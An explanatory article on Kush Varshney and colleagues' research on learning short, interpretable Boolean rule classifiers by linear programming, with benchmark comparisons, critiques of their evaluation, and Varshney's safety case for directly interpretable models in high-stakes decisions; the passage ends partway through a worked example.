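# Kush Varshney's early research on interpretable Boolean rule classifiers

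## Boolean rules and the 2013 method for learning a single clause

A Boolean rule classifier sorts cases into two groups with a short logical statement, such as "A and B, or C", where each letter stands for a yes/no fact about the case. A doctor or an auditor can read the whole classifier in a line or two and compare it with what they already know. Programs that learn such rules from data go back to the 1980s, but most build a rule piece by piece with heuristics. Between 2013 and 2017, a small group of researchers, most of them at IBM, tried to define exactly what makes a short rule good and then compute the rule by mathematical optimization.

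Kush Varshney and Dmitry Malioutov began this work at IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center in Yorktown Heights, New York. Malioutov had worked on recovering sparse signals from few measurements, and Varshney later argued that high-stakes decisions need models people can read.

### Features, clauses and two-level rules

The task is binary classification. Given past cases (samples) labeled 1 or 0, a program must produce a rule that labels new cases correctly. The rules work on binary features, meaning yes/no facts, so a continuous measurement such as blood pressure first needs thresholds. Each threshold yields two features, for example "below 140" and "140 or more", so a dataset of 60 measurements with ten thresholds each has 1,200 binary features.

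A clause is a set of binary features joined only by AND or only by OR. A two-level rule joins several clauses with the other operator. Su, Wei and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable Two-level Boolean Rule Learning for Classification*, give an example from earlier work on heart disease. It predicts that a 45-year-old man has a ten-year risk of coronary heart disease below 5% if

- he does not smoke, OR
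- his total cholesterol is below 160 AND his systolic blood pressure is below 140.

This rule is an OR of ANDs, or disjunctive normal form (DNF). It can also be written as an AND of ORs, or conjunctive normal form (CNF): "does not smoke OR cholesterol below 160" AND "does not smoke OR blood pressure below 140". The DNF version uses three features and the CNF version uses four, because "does not smoke" appears twice. Varshney and his co-authors use this count, the sparsity of a rule, to measure how easy the rule is to read. Because this rule is readable, anyone can see that it passes every non-smoker, regardless of cholesterol, and can object to that.

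Two-level rules can express any yes/no function of the features if negated features are available, but single clauses cannot. The heart-disease rule, for example, cannot be written as a single AND or a single OR.

By De Morgan's laws, an algorithm that learns only OR clauses can also learn AND clauses. For example, "cholesterol below 160 AND blood pressure below 140" is false exactly when "cholesterol 160 or more OR blood pressure 140 or more" is true. To learn an AND clause, one flips every feature and every label, learns an OR clause on the flipped data, and then joins the original forms of the chosen features with AND. The same flip turns a method for CNF rules into a method for DNF rules. The mathematics below deals with OR clauses.

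### Learning a clause as group testing

Group testing is the problem of finding a few faulty items in a large collection by testing the items in pools. A pool tests positive if it contains at least one faulty item. Malioutov and Malyutov (2012) trace the problem to the Second World War in *Boolean compressed sensing*, where they approach it with linear programming.

A year later, Malioutov and Varshney (2013) applied the idea to classification in *Exact Rule Learning via Boolean Compressed Sensing*. Each binary feature is an item, each training sample is a pool containing the features that are true of it, and the label is the test result. If the true clause is "A OR B", then A and B are the faulty items, so every sample with A or B has label 1 and every other sample has label 0. Learning the clause means finding a few features such that every positive pool contains at least one of them and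 no negative pool contains any. Unlike a chemist, who can design the pools, someone learning from hospital records has to use the pools already in the data.

In symbols, let a<sub>ij</sub> be 1 if sample i has feature j and 0 if not, and let w<sub>j</sub> be 1 if the clause includes feature j and 0 if not. There are n samples and d features. The method looks for the w<sub>j</sub> that minimize

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i \;+\; \theta\sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j$$

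The second sum is the number of features in the clause, and θ (theta) is the price of each one, so a higher θ gives a shorter rule that makes more mistakes. The ξ<sub>i</sub> are the errors. Their form depends on the label:

- For a positive sample, ξ<sub>i</sub> = max(0, 1 − Σ<sub>j</sub> a<sub>ij</sub>w<sub>j</sub>). This equals 1 if the sample has none of the chosen features, and 0 otherwise.
- For a negative sample, ξ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> a<sub>ij</sub>w<sub>j</sub>, the number of chosen features that the sample has.

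The method therefore penalizes the two kinds of mistake differently. The penalty for a missed positive is always 1, but the penalty for a negative sample with three of the chosen features is 3, which Su and colleagues later interpreted as the number of edits needed to correct the clause.

Finding the best clause is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Checking every clause is impractical, since 1,200 features allow about 20 trillion different clauses of five features. Malioutov and Varshney instead use a linear programming (LP) relaxation, which lets each w<sub>j</sub> take any value from 0 to 1, as if a clause could include half a feature. The objective and constraints are then all linear, so standard software can solve the problem efficiently. Compressed sensing, the field from which the paper takes its title, uses a similar step. To recover a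 sparse signal from few measurements, it replaces a count of nonzero entries with the sum of their absolute values.

The drawback is that the LP may return fractional weights. Suppose there are three positive samples, with features {1,2}, {2,3} and {1,3}, and no negative ones. If θ is below 1, the optimal solution avoids every error, so the weights of each pair must add up to at least 1. Adding the three requirements counts each weight twice, so the total weight is at least 1.5. The LP reaches that minimum by setting every weight to 1/2. A real clause needs a total weight of 2, because any single feature misses one sample, while any two features cover all three.

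The weights of 1/2 still have to be turned into a rule. A simple method, which Su and colleagues used as a baseline in 2015 before proposing a better one, keeps every feature with a weight above 0.2. In this example it keeps all three features, one more than necessary. Changing the cutoff does not help, because the weights are equal and any cutoff keeps all three features or none.

Shanbhag (2013), in *Exact Rule Learning Via Boolean Compressed Sensing*, a set of slides on the Malioutov and Varshney paper, tried the approach on a classic dataset of 150 iris flowers from three species. The resulting rule joins three conditions with AND: petal length at most 5.4, petal width at most 1.7, and petal width above 0.9. It describes a flower with petals of medium width, a trait that distinguishes the species versicolor from the other two.

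### When the linear program finds the exact rule

The main theoretical result from 2013 is that the LP relaxation is exact when the data satisfy a condition called K-disjunctness. Each feature is represented by a column, the list of samples that have it, and the union of several columns is the list of samples that have at least one of those features. A dataset is K-disjunct if no union of K columns contains any other column. According to Shanbhag's summary of the theorem, if a clause of K features accounts for the labels and the data are K-disjunct, the LP recovers that clause exactly.

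This is easy to show when the labels contain no errors. By the condition, the column of any feature outside the true clause is not contained in the union of the K true columns, so some sample has this feature and none of the true ones. That sample must be negative, and all features present in a negative sample must have weight 0, which eliminates every false feature. The column of any feature inside the true clause is not contained in the union of the other true columns, so some positive sample has this feature and no other true one. With the false features eliminated, only a full weight of 1 on this feature, not a fraction, can account for that sample.

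The three-sample example fails the condition at K = 2. Any two of its features together cover all three samples, so their union contains the remaining feature's column.

In an approximate version of the guarantee, if a fraction 1 − ε of all possible sets of K features satisfy the condition, the LP finds the correct clause with probability 1 − ε, where the probability is over which K features make up the true clause. This requirement is easier to meet because a few sets of features that overlap badly no longer invalidate the guarantee for the rest.

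Using two or more thresholds on one measurement breaks the strict condition. Everyone with a reading below 5 also has a reading below 10, so the column for "below 10" contains the column for "below 5", and the data are not even 1-disjunct. This problem affects nearly all the data on which the group tested its methods. Su and colleagues add that the known conditions are unlikely to hold throughout a noisy real dataset.

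Still, the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and nested features are often harmless. If the true rule is "below 5", one negative sample with a reading of 7 is enough to rule out "below 10". If the true rule is "below 10", a positive sample with a reading of 7 forces that feature in, and adding "below 5" then lengthens the clause for no benefit. Malioutov and Varshney described the method again in a 2017 book chapter and reported that on many practical datasets the LP gave a whole-number solution, or needed only a few extra steps of search to reach one. Picking features greedily, one at a time, has a similar worst-case guarantee, but in their experience the LP tended to find sparser clauses. On real data, this experience therefore supports the relaxation more than the theorem does.

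Thresholding also creates a more practical problem by making the linear program very large, which two follow-up papers with their IBM colleague Sanjeeb Dash address. Dash, Malioutov and Varshney (2014), in *Screening for learning classification rules via Boolean compressed sensing*, showed how to discard features safely before solving. Linear programming theory gives a lower bound, quick to compute, on the objective value of any clause that includes a given feature. If the bound is higher than the value of a clause already found, no optimal clause uses the feature, and its column can be removed. Dash, Malioutov and Varshney (2015), in *Learning interpretable classification rules using sequential row sampling*, reduced the number of samples instead. They solve the LP on a small part of the data and bound how far the result can be from the best one for the full set, so that training can stop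 once more samples would change little. An extension with Amin Emad learns checklists, which give a positive answer when at least M of N listed features hold. It uses a kind of group testing in which a pool must contain several faulty items to test positive. The one-line checklist "at least 6 of these 11" would take 462 clauses to write as an OR of ANDs.

### From one clause to a rule set

A single clause is often too simple for the data, so Malioutov and Varshney offer two ways to combine several. One of them, set covering, builds a DNF rule greedily. The program learns one AND clause on all the samples and removes every sample that the clause marks as positive. It then learns the next clause on the remaining samples, repeats the process, and joins the clauses with OR. The removed samples can be ignored because an OR is true as soon as one of its clauses is. For the same reason, if the first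 clause wrongly marks a healthy patient as ill, no later clause can correct the mistake, and the program never revises the first clause.

Boosting, the other way, gives each clause a weight and adds up the weights of the clauses that hold, which makes the classifier harder to read. Suppose three clauses have weights 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and a positive answer needs a total above 1. The two lighter clauses together are enough for a positive answer, but the heaviest alone is not. Even a reader who understands every clause has to add up weights to find out what the classifier will decide, which is impractical with twenty clauses. For this reason, Su and colleagues set boosting aside and count only set covering as a method for two-level rules.

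Malioutov and Varshney describe the accuracy of their approach as competitive, which can be checked against later results from Su, Wei and colleagues (2016). Their workshop paper, *Interpretable Two-Level Boolean Rule Learning for Classification*, has the same title as the 2015 one. It applied the one-clause method and set covering to all eight datasets from 2013, with ten thresholds per measurement and at most five clauses. The table gives the average test error in percent, with the average number of features in brackets where reported. CART and C5.0 are decision-tree programs (C5.0 here converts its trees to rules), and RIPPER is a greedy rule learner from 1995.

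| Dataset | One clause | Set covering | CART | C5.0 | RIPPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian liver patients | 28.6 | 28.6 (0.0) | 32.8 | 30.5 (45.5) | 31.9 (7.0) |
| Ionosphere | 9.7 | 10.5 (11.1) | 10.8 | 7.4 (13.6) | 10.0 (6.0) |
| Liver disorders | 45.8 | 41.7 (5.2) | 37.1 | 36.5 (46.6) | 35.4 (4.0) |
| Parkinson's | 16.4 | 14.9 (3.2) | 13.9 | 16.4 (16.6) | 10.7 (6.0) |
| Pima diabetes | 27.2 | 27.9 (2.4) | 27.3 | 24.9 (38.2) | 24.9 (5.0) |
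| Sonar | 34.6 | 28.8 (9.0) | 31.7 | 25.0 (27.3) | 25.5 (8.0) |
| Blood transfusion | 23.8 | 23.8 (0.0) | 25.4 | 21.7 (6.7) | 21.5 (5.0) |
| Breast cancer | 9.3 | 8.8 (8.7) | 8.4 | 6.5 (15.8) | 7.4 (6.0) |

"Competitive" is a fair description of set covering against CART, which it beats on four datasets and loses to on the other four. But in two of those wins, on the Indian liver and blood transfusion data, set covering used no features, so its "rule" gives every person the same answer. Those two wins reflect the difficulty of the datasets more than the quality of the rules.

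Set covering has lower error than C5.0 on only two of the eight datasets, but it uses fewer features on all eight, and far fewer on some. The difference in features is largest on a bigger dataset of telescope readings that Su and colleagues also tried. There, set covering used two features on average and had an error of 19.7%, while C5.0 used 367 and had an error of 14.1%. Many people would accept the extra error for a rule short enough to remember. Set covering does less well against RIPPER, which has the lower error on seven of the eight original datasets and also uses fewer features on four of those seven. Some of the differences in error are small relative to the standard errors of one to three points, but nearly all of them favor RIPPER.

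The extra clauses also help less than one might expect. Set covering improves on a single clause on four of the eight datasets, ties on the two where its rule is empty, and does slightly worse on ionosphere and Pima. Two-level rules can express far more than a single clause, so the greedy procedure, which fixes each clause before looking for the next, may be part of the reason. Su and colleagues do not discuss these small gains and say only that the greedy style of set covering leaves room for improvement.

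## Learning two-level rules: the 2015 and 2016 papers

Guolong Su of MIT joined Wei, Varshney and Malioutov to replace greedy set covering with methods that can go back and revise any clause of a rule. They published the methods in November 2015 and tested them more strictly in a short paper for a workshop at the ICML machine learning conference in June 2016. The same four then wrote a six-page IEEE workshop paper, *Learning sparse two-level boolean rules* (2016).

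The user sets a maximum number of clauses, R, and the program chooses the features for each one. The method is formulated for CNF rules, and flipping the features and labels gives DNF rules. Because a CNF rule joins its clauses with AND, a positive sample must satisfy every clause, while a negative sample must fail at least one. Negative samples cause most of the difficulty because the labels do not show which clause should reject each one.

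### Counting misclassified samples

The obvious goal is a rule that makes few mistakes and uses few features. Let w<sub>jr</sub> be 1 if clause r includes feature j and 0 if not, let y<sub>i</sub> be the true label of sample i, and let ŷ<sub>i</sub> be the rule's answer. The first formulation that Su and colleagues tried minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\hat{y}_i-y_i| \;+\; \theta\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_{j=1}^{d} w_{jr}$$

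The first sum is the number of misclassified samples, and θ is again the price of a feature. To turn this into a linear program, the authors replace AND and OR with arithmetic that gives the same answers on 0 and 1. For fractions there is more than one way to do this. An OR can equal the largest of its inputs, or their sum capped at 1, so two inputs of 1/2 give either 1/2 or 1. To keep the problem linear, the authors have to use whichever version makes a sample's error smaller. The error ψ<sub>i</sub> is then:

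- For a positive sample, the largest value of max(0, 1 − Σ<sub>j</sub> a<sub>ij</sub>w<sub>jr</sub>) over all the clauses.
- For a negative sample, max(0, Σ<sub>r</sub> β<sub>ir</sub> − (R − 1)), where β<sub>ir</sub> is the largest weight in clause r on any feature that the sample has.

With whole-number weights, each error is 1 for a misclassified sample and 0 otherwise. With fractional weights, the program can avoid errors without learning anything. For example, two clauses could each put a weight of 1/2 on "smokes", "does not smoke", "over 50" and "50 or under". Everyone has exactly two of these features. For a positive sample, the weights on those two features add up to 1 in each clause, so the error is 0. For a negative sample, the largest weight in each clause is 1/2, and 1/2 + 1/2 − 1 is also 0. This solution therefore has no errors on any dataset, whatever the labels, and its objective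 value is only 4θ. If θ is below 1/4, that is lower than the value for any whole-number rule that makes even one mistake.

Su and colleagues saw signs of this. The weights tended to be fractional and the errors could all be close to 0, which they attribute to the difference between the two versions of the arithmetic. On the Sonar dataset, where the task is to tell metal cylinders from rocks by their echoes, the method's test error rose from 25.5% with one clause to 28.4% with two and 30.8% with three.

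### Counting the edits a rule needs

The second formulation replaces the count of mistakes with the Hamming cost, the smallest number of features that must be added to or deleted from the rule to make it classify a sample correctly. For a positive sample, the cost is the number of clauses that are false, because adding one feature that the sample has makes a false clause true:

$$\eta_i=\sum_{r=1}^{R}\max\Big(0,\;1-\sum_{j=1}^{d}a_{ij}w_{jr}\Big)$$

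To reject a negative sample, one clause has to lose every feature that the sample has. The cheapest clause to change is the one with the fewest such features:

$$\eta_i=\min_{1\le r\le R}\;\sum_{j=1}^{d}a_{ij}w_{jr}$$

Take the rule (x1 OR x2) AND x3, with the negated features also available, and three samples that it gets wrong:

| Sample (x1, x2, x3) | True label | x1 OR x2 | x3 | Cost | One way to correct the rule |
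|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | Positive | True | False | 1 | Add x1 to the clause "x3" |
| (0, 0, 0) | Positive | False | False | 2 | Add "NOT x1" to both clauses |
| (1, 1, 1) | Negative | True | True | 1 | Delete x3 from its clause |

The error count is 3, but the Hamming cost is 4 because the rule is further from correct on (0, 0, 0) than on (1, 0, 0). This distinction helps a program that improves a rule step by step, because if a change makes one of two false clauses true, the Hamming cost falls even though the sample is still misclassified and the error count stays the same.

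Each cost is computed for one sample at a time, so it doesn't reflect how correcting that sample affects the others. For example, deleting x3 corrects the answer for (1, 1, 1) but leaves an empty clause, which is always false, so the new rule rejects everyone. The Hamming cost can also differ from users' priorities. One negative sample that needs three deletions has the same cost as three positive samples that each fail one clause, though most people would prefer one mistake to three.

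With a single clause, the Hamming cost equals the error term in the 2013 method. With several clauses, the minimum in the cost of negative samples makes the problem non-convex even with fractional weights, so a linear program can't solve it directly. But once each negative sample is assigned a clause to reject it, the problem splits into separate one-clause problems, which the 2013 linear program can solve. Su and colleagues propose two algorithms that make this assignment in different ways.

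### Relearning the clauses

Block coordinate descent relearns one clause at a time and leaves the others fixed. It sets aside every negative sample that another clause already rejects, then learns the chosen clause from the remaining negatives and all the positives. In the experiments, the program relearns each clause in turn and keeps the update that lowers the objective most.

In the example above, suppose θ is small. The clause "x1 OR x2" does not reject (1, 1, 1), so relearning the clause "x3" uses all three samples. "NOT x3" is true for both positives and false for the negative, so the rule becomes (x1 OR x2) AND (NOT x3). The Hamming cost falls from 4 to 1, whereas relearning "x1 OR x2" first would have reduced it only to 2. In the next round, "NOT x3" already rejects the negative sample, so the program relearns "x1 OR x2" from the two positives alone. "NOT x2" is true for both, and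 the new rule, (NOT x2) AND (NOT x3), classifies all three samples correctly.

Alternating minimization updates all the clauses at once. It first assigns each negative sample to the clause that needs the fewest deletions to reject it. In the example, (1, 1, 1) goes to "x3", which needs one deletion, while "x1 OR x2" needs two. If several clauses are equally close to rejecting a sample, the program averages the features of the negatives nearest to each clause and picks the clause whose average is most like the sample. Each clause then learns from all the positives and the negatives assigned to it, and the program repeats both steps. In the example, one round is enough to reach a correct rule.

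Both algorithms start from the rule found by set covering and run for at most 100 rounds. In a DNF rule, set covering removes the positive samples that earlier clauses accept, while block coordinate descent removes those that any other clause accepts, so it can correct an earlier clause in light of later ones. Neither algorithm is guaranteed to find the best rule, and the result can depend on the starting point.

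The final rule in the example has an unneeded clause, since "NOT x3" alone separates the three samples. To remove such clauses, Su and colleagues add an artificial feature that is true for every sample and carries little or no penalty. A clause that includes this feature is always true and drops out of the AND, so R becomes the maximum number of clauses. In the 2015 tests, this option generally made rules shorter, while the error stayed about the same or rose.

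### Rounding without redundant features

Both algorithms use the one-clause linear program, so they still have to turn fractional weights into a rule. Rounding the weights at a fixed cutoff can leave redundant features in a clause. For example, in "blood pressure below 120 OR below 140", the first condition adds nothing, and "blood pressure below 140 OR at least 120" is true for everyone.

The improved method considers only combinations without this kind of redundancy. For each measurement in an OR clause, it can choose no feature, one feature, or a pair with a gap between them, such as "below 120 OR 160 or more". Ten thresholds give 20 features, which form more than a million possible sets, but only 66 of those qualify. The method takes the measurements in order of their total weight in the linear program, tries every allowed combination for each, and keeps the one with the lowest objective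 value. Because it handles the measurements one at a time, it can still miss the best combination overall.

On Sonar, this rounding lowered the best test error of set covering from 25.5% to 22.1%. On the other three datasets in the 2015 paper, it changed the best error by about one percentage point or less.

### The 2016 test

For the workshop paper, Su and colleagues learned DNF rules with at most five clauses on ten datasets. Eight were the datasets from 2013, and the other two were larger: MAGIC, which contains telescope readings, and Musk, which describes molecules. They used ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and, for each part, learns a rule from the other nine and tests it on that part. The table gives the average test error in percent, with the average number of features in brackets.

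| Dataset | Block coordinate descent | Alternating minimization | Set covering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian liver patients | 28.6 (0.0) | 28.6 (0.0) | 28.6 (0.0) |
| Ionosphere | 9.4 (12.4) | 11.4 (12.9) | 10.5 (11.1) |
| Liver disorders | 37.1 (9.3) | 39.1 (7.7) | 41.7 (5.2) |
| MAGIC | 17.4 (11.4) | 17.0 (22.3) | 19.7 (2.0) |
| Musk | 7.5 (26.5) | 3.6 (63.7) | 8.1 (18.3) |
| Parkinson's | 12.8 (8.2) | 15.9 (12.6) | 14.9 (3.2) |
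| Pima diabetes | 26.8 (2.2) | 23.8 (2.0) | 27.9 (2.4) |
| Sonar | 29.8 (14.2) | 25.5 (23.6) | 28.8 (9.0) |
| Blood transfusion | 23.8 (0.0) | 23.8 (0.0) | 23.8 (0.0) |
| Breast cancer | 6.2 (13.6) | 6.5 (11.9) | 8.8 (8.7) |

Revising clauses lowers the error on most datasets. Block coordinate descent has lower error than set covering on seven datasets, ties on two and has higher error only on Sonar. Alternating minimization has lower error on six, ties on two and has higher error on two. Many of the gaps on the small datasets are within the standard errors. On MAGIC, both algorithms beat set covering by far more than the standard errors, but on Musk only alternating minimization does. The improvement usually requires more features. On Musk, alternating minimization cuts the error by more than half, but its rule uses 64 features, compared with 18 for set covering, and most people would find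 a rule that long hard to read.

Su and colleagues also ranked eight methods by error on each dataset and averaged the ranks, where 1 is best:

| Method | Mean rank |
|---|---|
| C5.0 | 2.6 |
| RIPPER | 2.8 |
| Block coordinate descent | 3.1 |
| Alternating minimization | 3.2 |
| Set covering | 4.9 |
| One clause | 5.5 |

The new algorithms clearly outperform the 2013 methods but do slightly worse than the two established programs. RIPPER does particularly well on the small datasets. On Liver disorders, Parkinson's and Sonar, it has lower error and uses fewer features than block coordinate descent.

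On the two large datasets, the new methods give much shorter rules than RIPPER or C5.0. On MAGIC, RIPPER has an error of 15.1% with 110 features, and C5.0 has 14.1% with 367. Alternating minimization has an error of 17.0% with 22 features, and block coordinate descent has 17.4% with 11. On Musk, alternating minimization matches RIPPER's error (3.6% against 3.7%) with 64 features instead of 92. The authors call for further study on large datasets, since two are too few to settle the comparison.

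### Constant rules and generous tuning

The mean ranks make the new algorithms look somewhat better than they are. On the Indian liver and blood transfusion datasets, their rules are empty, as are those from set covering. The data portal MaRDI lists 416 liver patients and 167 other people in the Indian dataset, so calling everyone a liver patient gives an error of 28.6%, the same as in the table. The group's four methods tie for first on that dataset and for third on blood transfusion. Without these two datasets, the mean ranks are 2.4 for C5.0, 2.6 for RIPPER, 3.4 for block coordinate descent and 3.5 for alternating minimization.

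A constant answer can be a reasonable result for a method that minimizes error and penalizes the use of features. On the Indian liver data, it has lower error than the rules from C5.0 and RIPPER. On the blood transfusion data, however, C5.0 and RIPPER do about two points better than the constant answer, so their rules capture a pattern that the new algorithms missed.

The 2015 paper reports better results, but it chose the settings in a way that flatters the methods. Su and colleagues tried 18 values of θ and one to five clauses, then reported the lowest test error among those 90 combinations. Some settings do well on a particular test set by luck, and picking the winner afterwards counts that luck as skill. In 2016 they chose θ by a second cross-validation inside the training data. The errors in percent for the four datasets that appear in both papers are:

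| Dataset | Block coordinate descent, 2015 | Block coordinate descent, 2016 | Alternating minimization, 2015 | Alternating minimization, 2016 | C5.0, both papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver disorders | 33.9 | 37.1 | 33.0 | 39.1 | 36.5 |
| Pima diabetes | 24.9 | 26.8 | 22.7 | 23.8 | 24.9 |
| Sonar | 20.2 | 29.8 | 18.3 | 25.5 | 25.0 |
| Parkinson's | 12.3 | 12.8 | 13.8 | 15.9 | 16.4 |

All eight errors are higher in the 2016 paper. With the 2015 figures, the new algorithms match or beat C5.0 in every comparison, but with the 2016 figures they beat it in only three of eight. Tuning may not explain the whole difference. The 2016 tests fixed the maximum at five clauses and let the program disable some of them, while the main 2015 tests tried each number of clauses separately without that option. The papers may also have used different thresholds, since the 2015 paper does not give the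 number of thresholds. The 2016 figures are still the better guide to how well the rules would do on new cases.

The 2015 paper also compares its rules on Pima with those of Hamming Clustering, an earlier method that builds rules by grouping similar samples. Hamming Clustering had an error of 25.0% with 85 features, while the new algorithms had errors of 24.9% and 22.7% with about six. Block coordinate descent's small advantage in error disappears in the 2016 test, but the difference in rule length is far too large to result from tuning.

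A more basic problem is that the Liver disorders results may be based on the wrong label. According to the dataset's page in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public collection of test datasets, many researchers have mistaken one of its columns for a diagnosis. The column only marks how the original researchers split their data for training and testing. Su and colleagues don't say in either paper which label they predict. If they used this column, their results on Liver disorders would not measure how well the rules predict liver disease.

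### Does a short rule mean a readable one?

Su and colleagues call sparsity a "mathematical proxy" for interpretability and cite a 2000 paper by the psychologist Jacob Feldman on Boolean complexity and how people learn concepts. Learning a concept from examples is a different task from checking a rule against a patient's record, and neither the 2015 nor the 2016 paper includes a test of whether people understand the rules. The experiments therefore show that the rules are short, but the claim that they are easy to understand depends on accepting sparsity as a proxy.

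Counting features makes sense because a reader has to check every condition, and hardly anyone could keep hundreds of them in mind. But by this count, "does not smoke" and an obscure laboratory measure are equally easy to read, and it makes no difference how the features are spread over clauses. A rule with no features also gets a perfect score, even though it gives a doctor no information about the patient.

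*Or's of And's for Interpretable Classification, with Application to Context-Aware Recommender Systems* (2015), by Tong Wang, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues, also presents a method for learning ORs of ANDs, but it lets users set preferences for the size and shape of the rule to suit their field. Su and colleagues object that it may be unclear how to choose the probabilities such a method needs. Their own method needs only a penalty per feature, which is simpler to set but cannot express a preference for a certain shape.

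The workshop paper prints one learned rule, which predicts Parkinson's disease from voice recordings. It says that a person has the disease if

- the voice fractal scaling exponent is above −6.7, OR
- the maximum vocal fundamental frequency is below 236.4 Hz AND the minimum is below 181.0 Hz AND shimmer (DDA) is below 0.0361 AND recurrence period density entropy is below 0.480.

Fundamental frequency is the pitch of the voice, and shimmer measures how much its loudness varies. The authors note that the rule fits what doctors know about Parkinson's, since patients' voices tend to be low and vary less in volume. The second clause might also partly separate men from women, because men's voices are usually lower.

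The first condition is probably mislabeled. According to the dataset description on OpenML, the fractal scaling exponent is a column called DFA. Its values are all positive, so everyone would pass "above −6.7" and the rule would diagnose everyone. The cutoff fits another column, spread1, which has negative values and measures variation in pitch. Someone who knows these measures could notice the problem from the printed rule alone, but most readers would not, even though the rule has only five features.

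## Varshney's case for directly interpretable models in high-stakes decisions

A voice specialist who notices the impossible cutoff in the printed Parkinson's rule can reject the rule before it misdiagnoses anyone. Varshney argues that high-stakes decisions need models that allow this kind of check. He made the argument in January 2016, between the first and second papers on two-level rules, starting from the engineering definition of safety.

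### Safety as more than a low average error

*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) follows engineering research in defining safety as reducing both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harmful outcomes. An unwanted outcome counts as harmful only if its effect on people is severe enough. Risk is the expected severity of harm, which one can calculate only by knowing the probabilities. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge about those probabilities. A bank that knows 3% of its borrowers default faces a risk. If it starts lending in a new country without knowing whether borrowers there resemble its old ones, it also faces epistemic uncertainty.

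Most machine learning programs look for the model h with the lowest average error on m training samples:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}L\big(h(x_i),y_i\big)$$

Here x<sub>i</sub> stands for the features of sample i, y<sub>i</sub> for its label, and L for the penalty for a wrong answer. This deals with risk, because with enough samples the average comes close to the expected error on new cases from the same population. It does not address epistemic uncertainty. The training data may come from a different population than the cases the model is used on. Some combinations of features may be so rare that the data contain nothing similar, so the model's answer depends on assumptions built into the learning method. A hospital that uses a model on only a handful of patients also can't rely on errors averaging out.

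Varshney finds that applications fall into two groups. Type A applications, such as medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing, can do people serious harm, and they tend to have few cases and unrepresentative data. Type B applications include choosing how much to compress a video stream and which news story to put at the top of a web page. Mistakes in these applications do little harm, and companies can train on billions of data points and test the results on millions of clicks. Varshney finds that high stakes and high uncertainty usually go together, though he sees no reason in principle why they should. Type A applications need safety measures beyond minimizing average error, which is enough for Type B.

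What counts as a safety issue is debatable. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, a longer version of the argument, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) mention that a biased advertising system could steer someone toward a lower-paying job. They don't count this as a safety issue because the harm is delayed and hypothetical, although someone who ends up in the worse job might consider it one.

### Readability as inherently safe design

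Engineers have four general strategies for safety, and Varshney finds a counterpart for each in machine learning:

| Strategy | Engineering example | Counterpart in machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | Keeping hydrogen out of an airship | Directly interpretable models, and features that cause the outcome |
| Safety reserves | Making a part stronger than its load requires | Limits on the worst-case error, or on the extra harm to a protected group |
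| Safe fail | An electrical fuse | Passing uncertain or unusual cases to a person |
| Procedural safeguards | Audits and posted warnings | Open data, and software that guides its users |

Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of controlling it. In a model, the hazard is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not in use. Deep neural networks and other complex models can achieve high accuracy by relying on such patterns, and it is very hard to know how they will behave when the patterns disappear. People can read and understand a directly interpretable model's own decision rule, so they can find such a pattern and remove it.

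Varshney accepts that this may lower measured accuracy. Test data usually come from the same source as training data and share their quirks, so a model that exploits those quirks scores better on an ordinary test. By this reasoning, the cross-validated errors of the rule learners could understate the value of short rules. The claimed benefit is also hard to verify, since an ordinary test can't detect it.

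Varshney and Alemzadeh describe a real case in which IBM wanted to predict which employees would resign within six months. The project team insisted on interpretability and used rules from C5.0. From these rules, the team noticed that a few of the predictive features came from contracts that required people to stay for a fixed period after IBM acquired their company, a pattern that would not hold in the future. The project also directly motivated research on learning rules by optimization.

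This example illustrates the benefit well, but it is a single case, and Varshney and Alemzadeh don't check whether another method would have found the same problem. A list of the most influential features in a black box, a model whose workings people can't follow, might also have pointed to the contracts. The airship comparison is also too generous, because removing the hydrogen prevents a hydrogen fire whoever flies the airship, but a readable model with a quirk is still dangerous until someone notices the quirk.

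Some problems are hard to see even in a readable rule. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe a model for approving solar-panel loans in rural India. Using an applicant's surname improved the model's accuracy by a couple of percentage points, but surname strongly indicated religion and caste. Anyone reading a rule can spot "surname" and delete it, but the rule does not show which other features may also be correlated with caste.

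### The objection to post hoc explanation

The longer paper rejects post hoc explanation as a form of inherently safe design because the explanation is not the rule that makes the predictions. Many researchers prefer this approach, in which they keep an accurate black box and use a separate method to explain its behavior afterwards. If an explanation matches the model in 98 of 100 cases, a reviewer who approves the explanation does not know how the model handles the other two, which may be the unusual cases that cause harm.

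Cynthia Rudin, a co-author of the "Or's of And's" method, made a stronger version of this argument in 2019. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022) write in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* that Rudin promoted directly interpretable models as the only alternative in high-risk applications. Rudin also argues that these models often lose little or no accuracy when the features are meaningful, while Varshney holds that a loss of accuracy may be worth accepting.

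Recent results give some support to the alternative of using a black box with explanations. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compares a black box with a readable additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature. The black box had an AUC (the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one) of 0.917, and the additive model had 0.900. Predictions reconstructed from explanations of the black box were nearly as accurate as the black box itself, so the paper concludes that a black box combined with explanations performs well.

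Varshney's objection is about rare cases, so a small average gap doesn't answer it. The same study also illustrates how explanations can fail. During development, the researchers found that the obvious way to read the output of LIME, a popular explanation method, reversed every explanation. They caught the mistake and added a software test for it, but a user who trusted the reversed explanations would have reached the opposite of the correct conclusion about the model.

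### A theorem about humans and machines

*Why Interpretability in Machine Learning?* (Varshney, Khanduri and colleagues, 2018) instead argues that the combined accuracy of the person and the model is what matters, because a person usually makes the final decision in high-stakes settings. In the paper's mathematical model, the machine sends the person one of k possible messages about a case. The person combines the message with private knowledge, such as an impression from an interview, and makes the best possible decision. A machine with two possible messages, "yes" and "no", represents a black box, and one with three or more represents an interpretable model.

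Suppose that positives and negatives are equally common. The machine's output is low, middle or high with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for positives, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for negatives. The human has an independent cue that is right 80% of the time. The table gives each combination as a percentage of all cases:

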